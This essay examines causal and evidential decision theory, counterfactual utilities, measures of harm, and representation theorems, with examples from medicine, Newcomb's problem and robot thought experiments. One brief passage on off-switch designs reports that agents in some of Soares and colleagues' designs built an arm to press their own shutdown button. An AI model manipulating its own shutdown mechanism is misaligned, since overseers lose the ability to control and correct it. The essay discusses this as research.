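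The 90% is a share of a very small expected harm. At 19.3 mg, their formula and parameters give an expected harm of about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. The result also depends on the assumption that random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same without the drug, so that it cancels out of the comparison. Nobody can check this assumption directly, as with Ruth's morning dive.

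### When someone else would have done it anyway

Alice steals Bob's golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, so under the definition Alice didn't harm him, yet most people would say that she did. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The case in which Tom is disappointed that a lifeguard is a few strokes behind him has the same structure, but with a rescue instead of a theft.

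Richens and colleagues deal with the theft by separating the routes through which Alice affects Bob:

```
Alice steals ───► Eve steals ───► Bob's clubs
      │                                ▲
      └────────────────────────────────┘
```

To compute "path-specific" harm, they change Alice's action but let the change pass only along chosen causal routes. If we block the route through Eve, she does nothing in the hypothetical, as in reality. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft has a harm of 1. This hypothetical is odd, since Eve held back only because Alice had already robbed Bob, but it isolates what Alice did to him. If Tom's utility function blocked the route through the lifeguard in the same way, Tom would get full credit for a rescue that the lifeguard was about to make.

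Blocking the route through Eve is not always appropriate. Suppose that Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1, which prevents Eve from stealing both dollars. Suppose instead that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. Richens and colleagues use the same causal model for both stories, with a utility of 2 if neither Alice nor Eve acts, 1 for what Alice does and 0 for what Eve would have done.

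| | Alice steals $1 | Alice shoots Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with Eve's response included | 0 | 0 |
| Harm with Eve held back | 1 | 1 |

They use the bottom row for the theft and the top row for the shooting, because Alice fired to stop Eve. That seems right, but it relies on Alice's motive, which isn't in the model.

### A default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that modellers who are free to choose the paths can get whatever answer they want. They would like a principle for choosing. Their own definition has two conditions. An action harms someone if:

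- the outcome leaves her below a default level of utility, and
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Here, an action "caused" the worse outcome if the alternative would have led to the better one with some other variables held at their actual values. The definition allows any set of variables to be held this way, so no one has to select a path to conclude that Alice harmed Bob.

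The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit him. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so his default is to have none and Batman hasn't harmed him. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, his default may include the clubs, and then Batman has harmed him. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but perhaps not in Europe. Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by changing the baseline action.

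The two accounts disagree about other cases. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a medicine, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is worse than the illness. If the baseline is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action is the baseline action, so the harm it does is 0. Beckers and colleagues think this shows that a default action is the wrong standard. Richens and colleagues reply that a baseline is only a comparison and doesn't have to be the right thing to do. Compared with no treatment, the medicine did harm the patient.

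They also offer counterexamples of their own. A soldier is drowning within range of two enemy snipers. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. On the rival definition, the officer harmed the soldier, because the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt if the first sniper had still held fire. But the first sniper would have fired, so a rescue attempt could not have saved him.

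In another case, Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount, so he ends up with $1 again. If his default is $1, he isn't below it, so Alice's theft doesn't count as harm. It would count only if his default were higher than what he started with.

*Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper by Beckers and his co-authors, measures how much harm an action does. According to Richens and colleagues, it compares each outcome with the best one that any alternative could have caused. The mild drug then counts as harmful because, in the model above, 16% of all patients die after taking it but would have survived on the risky one. A doctor who could identify these patients in advance might reasonably agree that the mild drug is harmful, but people who ask whether a drug is harmful usually want to compare it with taking nothing. Beckers and his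 co-authors also warn that adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers for a whole society.

The verdict can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks Betty's arm. If Veronica's only alternative was to let Betty drown, she did Betty no harm. If she could have pulled Betty out without injury, she may have harmed her, depending on the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute about an autonomous car that swerves into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, slightly injuring the driver. The manufacturer compares the swerve with a worse collision, while the driver compares it with being alerted in time to avoid both. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle who is right, but they use their model to show what the two sides disagree about.

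"Bob would have been better off" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a baseline or default, the available alternatives, and the events to hold constant. Richens and colleagues compare this to choosing a control group for a trial. The experimenter can measure an effect relative to that group but can't learn from the trial which group to use. Likewise, Tom can't learn from a causal model which comparison he ought to care about.

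### Two models that fit every trial

Suppose we have settled that the baseline is no treatment. In a large trial, half of the treated patients survive, and so do half of the untreated patients. At least two models fit this result. In the "no-effect" model, the treatment has no effect on anyone. In the "mixed" model, it saves half of the patients who would have died without it and kills an equal number who would have lived.

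| Type of patient | No-effect model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Lives either way | 50% | 25% |
| Lives only if treated | 0% | 25% |
| Lives only if left untreated | 0% | 25% |
| Dies either way | 50% | 25% |
| **Survival rate with treatment** | 50% | 50% |
| **Survival rate without treatment** | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected harm of treating** | 0 | 0.25 |

To complete the mixed model, suppose each patient has two independent hidden factors, each favourable half the time. One determines whether she survives without treatment, and the other whether she survives with it. In the no-effect model, a single factor determines both. Doctors can't measure these factors, which are unrelated to anything doctors can measure and to who gets treated. Both models then predict 50% survival in every trial, in every subgroup and in ordinary hospital records.

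A causal doctor with Ruth's values is indifferent about treating, whichever model is true. A doctor with Tom's values, who wants to have saved someone, gains nothing by treating under the no-effect model but values treating at 0.25 under the mixed model. A harm-averse doctor is indifferent under the no-effect model and refuses to treat under the mixed model. An agent who values actual outcomes alone needs to know only the effects of her possible interventions to choose causally. If her utilities also depend on counterfactual outcomes, she generally needs to know how the potential outcomes are related within the same person.

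Some counterfactual utilities don't require this. For a causal agent, Nina's difference utility depends only on the two survival rates, so treating is worth 0 to her in both models. The same is true of any utility that is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, which is the kind Koch and colleagues found easier to estimate.

Richens and colleagues use pairs of models like these to prove a result about learning algorithms, most of which optimize an objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. Under mild conditions, optimizing any such objective leads to a needlessly harmful action in some environment. In the main step of the proof, they construct two environments with identical statistics but different harms, so that one action is more harmful in the first and another is more harmful in the second. The objective ranks the actions the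 same way in both environments, so the ranking must be wrong in at least one.

They conclude that an agent needs counterfactual reasoning to avoid harm reliably. But their harm-averse agent succeeds because it already knows which environment it is in. If it had only the statistics, it couldn't tell the two environments apart either. The theorem shows that the objective leaves out something the agent should care about, but it doesn't show that the agent can learn it.

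### How far data can narrow the answer

Data can still put limits on harm. Let p1 be the survival rate with treatment and p0 the rate without it. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, then:

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ expected harm ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

A patient harmed by the treatment would have lived without it and dies with it, so the share of patients harmed can't exceed the share who would live without it or the share who die with it. If the treatment lowers the survival rate, the share harmed must be at least as large as the drop. For the treatment with 50% survival either way, the share harmed could be anything from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5, the treatment kills everyone who would have lived without it and saves everyone else.

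Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the true model is unknown, which ensures that the agent never does more harm than its harm aversion allows. They don't discuss a drawback, which is that this cautious agent can't distinguish the drugs that the definition was designed to separate. The mild drug and the risky drug both have 80% survival, so the upper limit is 0.2 for each. If λ is above 1.5, the agent refuses to give either drug, including the one that never harms anyone.

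Assumptions about mechanisms can narrow the range. If doctors know that a treatment never kills anyone, its harm is 0 and its benefit is p1 − p0. Another method combines a trial with records of what patients choose outside it. Suppose that outside the trial, half of patients choose the treatment, half decline it, and everyone survives. In the trial, the survival rate is 50% with or without treatment. The patients who would have chosen treatment all survive when they get it. They make up half of the treated group and so account for all its survivors, which means the patients who would have declined must die when treated. By the same reasoning, those who would have chosen treatment die without it. The treatment saves half of patients and kills the other half, so its harm is exactly 0.5.

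This discovery would be just as valuable to a doctor with Ruth's values, who could save everyone by letting patients choose. When the hidden types have some observable sign, knowing about them improves ordinary decisions too. Without such a sign, the types matter only to agents with counterfactual utilities, and the data can't reveal them.

### Should a decision depend on facts that no trial can reveal?

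The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that decisions don't need counterfactuals. A doctor has to predict what will happen to this patient with and without treatment, then choose the better prospect. She will never see both outcomes in one patient, so on this view her decision shouldn't depend on how they are related. The no-effect and mixed models make the same predictions for each option, so she should do the same thing whichever is true.

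Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, by contrast, hold that doctors and patients should consider how likely a treatment is to save this particular patient and how likely it is to kill her. Average effects can conceal these probabilities. In their view, combining trial data with records of patients' own choices gives useful limits on the probabilities and can sometimes determine them exactly.

Dawid's argument is convincing for anyone with Ruth's values. Against Tom, it assumes that only the actual outcome matters, which he denies. But it does raise a practical difficulty for him. Suppose that the treatment with 50% survival is also cheaper, and that a harm-averse doctor with λ = 1 counts the saving as worth 0.05 per patient. She should treat if her credence in the mixed model is below 20%, and otherwise refuse. If two such doctors start with credences on either side of 20%, no number of trials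 will make them agree. Neither is incoherent, but their patients could reasonably ask why this difference should affect their treatment.

### What does an evidential agent mean by a cause?

An evidential Tom needs a causal model for his utility function, and he could get it from his own beliefs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has defended the view that, for an evidential agent, causal facts are patterns of conditional independence among the agent's beliefs. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning about one gives us no evidence about the other. For example, a barometer reading is evidence of a storm, but not for someone who already knows the air pressure.

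Christiano imagines a causal diagram that includes the agent's decision process. If her beliefs have all the independences that the diagram implies, and she conditions on everything that feeds into her decision, then conditioning on an act gives the same answer as intervening on it. An evidential agent can therefore reason about ordinary causes and effects without treating causation as anything more than these patterns. Ruth's first beach doesn't meet the second condition, because she never noticed the noise that influenced her.

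Critics point out that different causal diagrams can imply the same independences. If A causes B and B causes C, then A and C are independent given B. The same is true if C causes B and B causes A. But intervening on B affects only C in the first diagram and only A in the second.

Christiano replies by adding the agent's decision to the diagrams. Suppose she can influence A. If A causes B and B causes C, her decision is evidence about C. If the arrows between A, B and C run the other way, her decision still affects A but tells her nothing about B or C, so the two diagrams now imply different statistics. This is a good reply when the agent wants to know the effects of her own acts, but it doesn't determine the effects of changing things she can't influence.

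*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?*, a forum post, illustrates the problem with a circuit in which a 1,000-ohm resistor carries one milliamp at one volt. These readings are the same whether the power supply holds the voltage or the current constant. If someone swaps in a 2,000-ohm resistor, a constant-voltage supply still gives one volt but only half a milliamp, whereas a constant-current supply still gives one milliamp but at two volts. The post argues that a causal model of the circuit must include the supply, because the supply determines what changing the resistor would do.

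One commenter objected that unless somebody actually swaps the resistor, this explains one counterfactual with another. The post's author agreed that counterfactuals ultimately belong to our models, but added that a useful model has to match the world, which limits the choice. Another commenter recommended giving up counterfactuals and asking only what will happen if we make the change in a similar set-up. That works for circuits, which we can rebuild, but not for Tom, who cares about a particular swimmer on a particular morning.

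The two models of the treatment raise a further difficulty for Christiano's view. Treatment is statistically independent of survival in both the mixed model and the no-effect model. Researchers who infer causal diagrams from data often assume "faithfulness", which rules out independences that arise only because effects happen to cancel. Under that assumption, they would conclude that the treatment does nothing. This is false in the mixed model, where the treatment determines whether half the patients live or die and saves exactly as many as it kills.

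An evidential agent can avoid this mistake by having beliefs about the hidden factors. Given both factors, survival depends on treatment in the mixed model, which distinguishes it from the other model. But the same probabilities also fit a third model, in which a fair coin determines whether the patient survives, regardless of treatment. Her factors are set afterwards. The factor for the option she received is set to match her actual outcome, and a new coin toss determines the other. Every combination of treatment, factors and survival is as likely as in the mixed model, but the treatment never affects anyone's survival.

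We can rule out the third story if we know that patients have their factors before they receive treatment, since causes come before their effects. But the order of events is not a pattern of conditional independence, so an evidential Tom can't learn it from the probabilities of who dived, who was strong and who survived. He can still have beliefs about that order and use them to work out whether the swimmer would have died.

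## Can the two uses of causality really be kept apart?

In the formula that separates weights from values, causal reasoning can affect either the weights or the values. But many pairs of weights and values have the same product, so a critic can ask whether there is any fact about which of the two contains the causal reasoning.

### Turning a causal agent into an evidential one

Take any causal agent, with credences P and utilities v(a, K). Give an evidential agent the same credences and this utility function:

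v*(a, K) = v(a, K) × P(K) / P(K given a)

The evidential agent weights each utility by P(K given a), which cancels:

EDT value of a = sum over K of P(K given a) × v(a, K) × P(K) / P(K given a)

= sum over K of P(K) × v(a, K)

The last line is the CDT value of a under the original utilities, so the two agents rank all actions alike.

For example, suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 50% that the closed box is full, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Her rewritten utilities are:

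| | Closed box is full | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 505,051 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 50,050,000 | 505 |

The evidential value of one-boxing is then 0.99 × 505,051 = 500,000, and that of two-boxing is 0.01 × 50,050,000 + 0.99 × 505 = 501,000, so the agent takes both boxes. A causal agent with ordinary utilities would calculate the same values.

The formula divides by P(K given a), so it fails if an act rules out a hypothesis that has positive probability. If the predictor never made mistakes, two-boxing would rule out a full box. The causal agent would still give the full box a weight of 0.5, and no finite utility multiplied by zero can reproduce that term. A cruder method avoids this problem by setting v*(a, K) to the CDT value of a, whatever K is, so that two-boxing is worth 501,000 and one-boxing 500,000.

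The rewriting also works in reverse. If we multiply an evidential agent's utilities by P(K given a) / P(K), a causal agent with the new utilities will make the same choices. A full box is then worth 1,980,000 to a one-boxer, and she takes one box by causal reasoning. So if rewriting showed that Nina was secretly a causal decision theorist, it would also show that every causal decision theorist was secretly an evidential one, which few people on either side of Newcomb's problem would accept.

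### Utilities that contain credences

The rewritten utilities are strange. They make $1,001,000 about 99 times as valuable as $1,000,000, only because the agent would be surprised to find the money there after taking both boxes. They also have to change whenever her credences change.

Paul's button shows this more clearly. When he thought he probably wouldn't press it, his credence that he was a psychopath was 5%, and the causal value of pressing was 4.5. For evidential reasoning to give the same value, his utility for pressing and dying must rise from −100 to −5.6, and his utility for pressing and surviving must rise from 10 to 95.

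Suppose Paul becomes 50% confident that he will press, but doesn't change his mind about what pressing would indicate. His credence that he is a psychopath rises to 47%, and the causal value of pressing drops to −41.7. The evidential calculation uses only the probabilities given each act, which haven't changed, so pressing is still worth 4.5 with the rewritten utilities. To match the causal value, he has to rewrite them again, to −52.2 for dying and 53 for surviving. It would be absurd to say that Paul now minds death nine times as much because he has become more confident that he will press a button.

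More generally, an act's evidential value depends on what the act indicates, while its causal value can also depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act. If only those probabilities change, a causal agent may reverse her ranking of the acts, but an evidential agent with fixed utilities can't. So an evidential agent can agree with CDT in every case only if her utilities depend on her credences.

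This suggests a test. The separation between valuing and choosing is real if we can state v(a, K) without mentioning the agent's probabilities.

The difference utility passes, because it depends only on the act and on what each act would bring about. Nina values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing whether the predictor is right 99% or 60% of the time, and whatever she expects to do. Tom's wish to have made the difference also passes, as does the measure of harm that Richens and colleagues proposed. Their formula contains a probability only because the agent is unsure which K is true, and the harm has a definite size once K is given.

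Some designs for agents with an off switch fail. The self-adjusting payment that Soares and colleagues examined includes the utility the agent expects if the button stays up, which is one of its credences in another form. A later design added the utility the agent would have got with the button in the other position. It passes if the hypothetical keeps the actual result of the coin toss, and fails if the agent computes that utility from what it believed before the toss. The two designs that fail are also the ones in which the agent built an arm to press its own button.

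An agent is harder to classify if she pays Omega because she gives the heads world a weight equal to the old odds. With a real coin, she could say the weight is the coin's physical chance of landing heads, a fact about the coin. A digit of π has no such chance, so the weight can only be her own earlier credence.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a preference is really a choice rule, because people can care about credences for their own sake. A driver might want never to do anything that she thinks has more than a one-in-a-million chance of killing a child. We can't state this preference without mentioning her probabilities, but it is clearly something she wants. Unlike Paul, she would describe what she cares about the same way before and after changing her mind about how dangerous a particular road is.

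### Recovering a causal model from preferences

The test assumes that agents have beliefs about what would have happened. One might object that these beliefs are nothing more than a way of choosing. If we can learn what someone thinks would happen only from how she ranks her options, then an agent who doesn't choose causally may have no such beliefs, and Tom's utility function would lack the beliefs it depends on.

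Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* shows how much one can infer about an agent's causal beliefs from its preferences. The agent ranks interventions, each of which sets some variables to chosen values, and conditional plans of the form "if this is true, do A, and otherwise do B".

Their example is the US Federal Reserve, which is deciding whether to set a high or a low interest rate. In their model, a high rate always keeps inflation low, but it reduces employment unless the economy is growing fast. The Fed's utility is twice the level of employment minus the level of inflation, where each level is 0 or 1:

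| | Growth is high | Growth is low |
|---|---|---|
| High interest rate | 2 | 0 |
| Low interest rate | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we know the Fed's preferences but not its model. We could ask it to compare a high interest rate with a high interest rate plus a decree that forces inflation down. If the Fed cares about inflation and is still indifferent, it must think that the high rate would bring inflation down anyway. Halpern and Piermont use comparisons like this one to recover every equation in the model. They assume five axioms:

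- Cancellation: suppose the agent compares two lists of plans, item by item, and in every situation the lists prescribe the same interventions the same number of times. Then she can't find every plan in one list at least as good as its counterpart and strictly prefer one of them.
- Model uniqueness: she has no doubts about the equations, only about the background conditions.
- Definiteness: after any intervention, every other variable has some value.
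- Centeredness: setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, as in the consistency rule.
- Recursivity: there are no causal loops.

They prove that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some causal model, probability distribution and utility function represent them by expected utility. Model uniqueness is less restrictive than it looks. For example, if the Fed is unsure whether interest rates affect inflation, we can add a background variable that turns the effect on or off, and treat the Fed's doubt as uncertainty about that variable's value.

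The model is unique only if the agent's preferences determine a single value for each variable after each intervention. If she is indifferent between two results, we cannot tell from her preferences which one she expects.

The probabilities and utilities are not unique even when the model is. Halpern and Piermont let utility depend on the background conditions as well as on the results, so the rewriting trick applies. Suppose one Fed thinks high growth is 60% likely. It values a high rate at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and a low rate at 1. A second Fed thinks high growth is 75% likely, but everything matters half as much to it when growth is high. It values a high rate at 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and a low rate at 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625. All of its values are five-eighths of the first Fed's, so the two rank every plan the same way. We can infer from their preferences what they think interest rates do, but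 not how likely they think high growth is or how much the results matter to them when growth is high.

For the same reason, the theorem can't isolate a counterfactual preference. On the beach without a lifeguard, Tom has a utility of 1 when he helps a weak swimmer and she lives. Tim would have the same utilities, though he has never wondered what would have happened without him and just enjoys rescuing weak swimmers. They would make the same choices about whether to help. If a lifeguard started watching the beach, their choices would differ, because Tom, unlike Tim, would lose interest in anyone the lifeguard was about to save.

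### Agents the theorem leaves out

The cancellation axiom excludes many evidential agents. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can't touch the boxes and instead instructs a friend who can see inside the closed one. The predictor, which is still right 99% of the time, leaves that box empty only if it expects the instruction "take both boxes, whatever you see".

| Instruction | Chance that the closed box is full | Evidential value |
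|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 99% | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |
| Take only the closed box if it is full, and both if it is empty | 99% | $990,010 |
| Take both boxes if the closed one is full, and only the closed one if it is empty | 99% | $990,990 |

She prefers the third instruction to the first and the fourth to the second. But whether the closed box is full or empty, one of the first two instructions is to take one box and the other is to take both, and the same is true of the last two. Her preferences therefore violate cancellation, and no causal model represents them in Halpern and Piermont's sense. Yet she can be certain that taking the open box adds $1,000. Their method can't recover this causal belief, because each instruction is also evidence about the predictor.

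One could conclude that her belief isn't really causal. On the most radical version of this view, counterfactuals get their meaning from their role in preference. "What you would get if you did A" then refers to whatever quantity a rational agent averages, weighted by her credences, to work out how much A is worth. Causal decision theory has always relied on some such quantity. Gallow notes that its earliest formulations used counterfactuals and contained very little about causation.

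EDT has no quantity of this kind. Suppose again that the agent has a 50% credence that she will one-box, and assigns one-boxing an evidential value of $990,000. In the cases where she one-boxes, she gets $990,000 on average. For the overall average to be $990,000, one-boxing would have to be worth $990,000 on average in the cases where she takes both boxes, although the closed box is almost always empty then. If the predictor were right only 60% of the time, that figure would have to be $600,000. Since the figure has to change with her credences in this way, it isn't what she would have got from the boxes.

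So if counterfactuals had meaning only through this role, an evidential Tom's wish would be meaningless. But a weak point in this argument is that preference covers much more than choice.

### Preferring that something is true

Schwarz also gives an informal account, in which someone causally prefers X to Y if she judges that it would be better if X were the case than if Y were, and evidentially prefers X to Y if she judges that it is better if X is the case than if Y is. Evidential preference is like preferring one piece of news to another, and she can have it towards things she can't influence.

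An hour after rescuing the swimmer, Tom would rather hear that she would have died without him than that she would have been fine, even though he has nothing left to choose. If a counterfactual gets its meaning from its role in preference, this preference is part of that role, and an evidential agent can have it.

Schwarz adds that the two kinds of preference coincide for propositions specific enough to settle everything that matters to the agent. "She lived, and would have died if I had stayed" is specific enough for Tom, so a causal Tom and an evidential Tom agree about how good it is. They can disagree about less specific propositions, such as "I dive", which leaves open what sort of swimmer is in the water. The best reply to the objection is therefore that the utilities v(a, K) belong to the propositions on which both theories agree, and the choice rule matters only when the agent has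 to average over them.

A defender of the objection might answer that a preference about news is weak evidence of belief, because only choices show what someone really believes. But choices don't fully determine a causal agent's counterfactual beliefs either. For example, a causal doctor who wants only survival was indifferent about the treatment when 50% of patients survived with or without it, whether she thought it did nothing or saved as many people as it killed. Halpern and Piermont's method could reveal her belief by asking her to rank the plan "treat everyone except those whom the treatment would kill". Survival under this plan is 75% if the treatment saves and kills, and 50% if it does nothing. But nobody can carry out the plan, because the types are hidden. If her preferences about impossible plans count as evidence of what she believes, Tom's preferences about news should count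 too.

Choices can also fail to reveal causal preferences in simpler cases. Schwarz gives an example with a highly reliable predictor, whose forecast the agent can't affect:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Choose B | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Choose C | 5 | 10 | 9 |

If the agent thinks the three forecasts equally likely, A has a causal expected utility of about 5.3 and B and C each have 8, so she causally prefers B to A. But as she becomes inclined to choose B, she becomes more confident that the predictor expected B, in which case A would give her more utility. If she leans towards C, B would give her more. According to Schwarz, only A is stable, and rational deliberation should lead her to choose it. Her choice reveals a third kind of preference, which depends on her final credences and the available options. Schwarz says he doesn't know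 whether probabilities and utilities can be derived from it.

The forum post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that a person's counterfactual expectations should match her conditional ones, because otherwise she is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she finds acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. It concludes that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals. The post describes itself as a rough work in progress and acknowledges that evidential agents do silly things in a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

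If this were right for the counterfactuals in utility functions, Nina's preferences would change completely. She would have got $990,000 by one-boxing, so taking both boxes would have a difference utility of $11,000 − $990,000 = −$979,000. A plain evidential agent compares the two acts in exactly this way, so counterfactual values would add nothing.

But an argument from bets applies only to bets that someone can settle. A bet on what happens if Nina takes one box can be settled if she takes one box and is called off if she doesn't, so conditional probabilities are the right guide to it. This morning, she took both boxes. People can settle a bet on what she would have found by taking only the closed box only if they already accept that her choice didn't alter the contents. If they do, they can look in the box, and it will almost certainly be empty. So for after-the-fact comparisons like hers,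 the argument from bets supports the causal answer.

### Utility as a summary of behaviour

Another objection is that an agent's utility function is only a convenient description of what the agent does. It came up in a debate about agents that are computer programs.

If a program's code determines its action, a world in which the same code produces a different action is logically impossible. The post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* argues that nobody has given a good account of such worlds, and that nobody could, because reasoning about them soon leads to contradictions. It proposes two alternatives. Counterfactual nonrealism is the view that there are no facts about what would have happened. Under "policy-dependent source code", an agent that acted differently would have had different code.

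Someone in the discussion of the post asked what it means for an agent with a known goal to consider acting against it. Suppose a program's goal is to turn left as often as possible, and it considers turning right on the tenth turn. It could imagine that turning right somehow serves its goal, that it has some other goal, or that it isn't a maximiser. The defender of policy-dependent code thought the first option the strangest. On this view, a utility function is a rationalisation of a coherent policy, and what the agent calls its goal is only a preliminary idea. An agent that turns right therefore doesn't have the utility function it thought it had.

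If that is all a utility function is, it seems pointless to ask whether Nina's causal reasoning belongs to her values or to her choice rule. She takes both boxes, and it is equally accurate to summarize her as an evidential agent with a difference utility or as a causal agent who likes money.

This would be correct if her policy covered only Newcomb's problem. But a policy that also covers Paul's button distinguishes the two descriptions, and we can extend it to what she would do if her beliefs were different. An observer could then raise her confidence that she will press, without changing what pressing indicates, and see whether her ranking ever reverses. If it does, no evidential summary with fixed utilities fits her. Letting the utilities change with her credences would save the evidential summary, but it would also allow a summary of any behaviour, so the summary would no longer predict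 anything. So even someone who regards utilities as summaries has a reason to prefer summaries that pass the credence-free test.

The objection also makes Tom's hypothetical seem more mysterious than it is. When he asks what would have happened if he had stayed on the beach, he is asking only what would have happened to the swimmer. The do-operator cuts the act off from his wishes too, so he doesn't have to imagine wanting to stay.

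A designer of artificial agents would probably find the objection odd. She writes a decision procedure that takes beliefs and options as input and returns an action, and she can test it on many problems with any utility function she likes. The utility function exists before there is any behaviour to summarise, and she can change either it or the choice rule without changing the other. The decisions of a person or an animal also tend to serve common purposes, and we can often recognise a purpose because the agent pursues it by different means when its beliefs change. It is less clear that every natural agent has separate parts for its values and its choice rule.

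### Robots that don't know what they want

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, another forum post, describes agents with separate parts of this kind in order to repair the old example in which smoking is a sign of cancer but doesn't cause it. The post argues that the original is ill-posed, because if everyone with the gene is an evidential agent, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be a sign of anything.

The repaired version has two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because of the cost. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke.

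Each robot has an epistemic module, which holds its beliefs, and a decision module, which combines those beliefs with its utility function. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function or to the workings of the decision module, so a robot can learn its type only from its actions. This rules out the reply that an agent can learn everything relevant by noticing its own urges.

A causal smoke-lover smokes, since smoking is worth 10 more than abstaining whether or not the hunter is coming. An evidential smoke-lover would abstain if only smoke-lovers smoked, because smoking would then be a sign of certain destruction. It would smoke if robots smoked only in occasional random experiments, because smoking would then be no sign of destruction. The solution lies between these two cases. A commenter worked out that when the types are equally common, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often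 as they would by random experiment. If robots experiment 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5% of the time, and this would rise to about 53% if 95% of robots were smoke-lovers.

The robots gain nothing by abstaining, because the hunter destroys them anyway. According to the post, updateless reasoning doesn't help either, because the robots have no useful earlier standpoint from which to choose a policy.

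These robots are a problem for the view that utilities only summarise behaviour. Someone who watched the evidential smoke-lovers abstain 98.5% of the time might conclude that they barely cared about smoking, but the utility of smoking in their decision modules is 10. According to the post, this is a bad way to build an agent, but it is not an unrealistic extrapolation of current AI systems or a particularly bad model of how little people know about their own values.

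Counterfactual utilities don't appear in the post, but a difference utility with not smoking as the baseline would solve the robots' problem. A smoke-lover would value smoking at −90 − (−100) = 10 if the hunter is coming and at 10 − 0 = 10 if he isn't. The evidence that smoking provides would no longer matter, so the smoke-lover would smoke. The other robots would value smoking at −1 in both cases and abstain. All the robots would still choose by EDT, and their utilities would contain no credences.

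A commenter constructed a similar case in which CDT seems to do worse. The smoke-lover in this case doesn't mind being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to it if the hunter comes, but −90 if he doesn't, because it will live to suffer a terrible illness. Not smoking is worth 0. A causal smoke-lover that gives the hunter a 50% chance of coming values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that if it smokes, the hunter will come, because the other type of robot would never smoke. It therefore smokes and gets 10.

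The commenter blamed an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. The robots are unsure of their type when they assign probabilities, but they use the utilities of a definite type. The commenter suggested averaging over both types' utilities as well. In the original case, this would have the bad side effect of making every robot smoke, including those that dislike smoking, because each would value smoking 4.5 more than abstaining (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5).

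Another commenter defended the causal verdict with a story about a magic sword that helps good people and curses evil people with lifelong itching. A good person who doesn't know that she is good, and who lives among mostly evil people, would be unwise to pick it up. A human might notice a warm feeling at the thought of using the sword well and take this as a sign that she is good, but the robots have no such feelings, and their only sign is the act itself.

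The post's author tried to get the advantages of both theories with a rule that scores each act by its "gain":

gain of a = E[U given a] − E[U given a, do(the other act)]

This is the comparison between two acts that Gallow recommends, and it puts the do-operator in the choice rule. In the original case, smoking has a gain of 10 and not smoking has a gain of −10, if smoke-lovers smoke and the others don't. In the commenter's case, smoking again has a gain of 10. But if a robot that abstains is equally likely to be of either type, abstaining has a gain of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 90 = 40, so the smoke-lover abstains, as it would under CDT.

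An evidential smoke-lover with a difference utility smokes in both cases if its baseline is not smoking. If its baseline is smoking, it still smokes in the original case, where abstaining scores −10, but it abstains in the commenter's case, where abstaining scores 40 and smoking 0. The gain rule differs from the difference utility, although both use the do-operator in the same way and people understandably suspect that they are one theory. The gain rule changes the standard of comparison with each act, whereas a robot with a difference utility has a single standard, which its designer has to choose.
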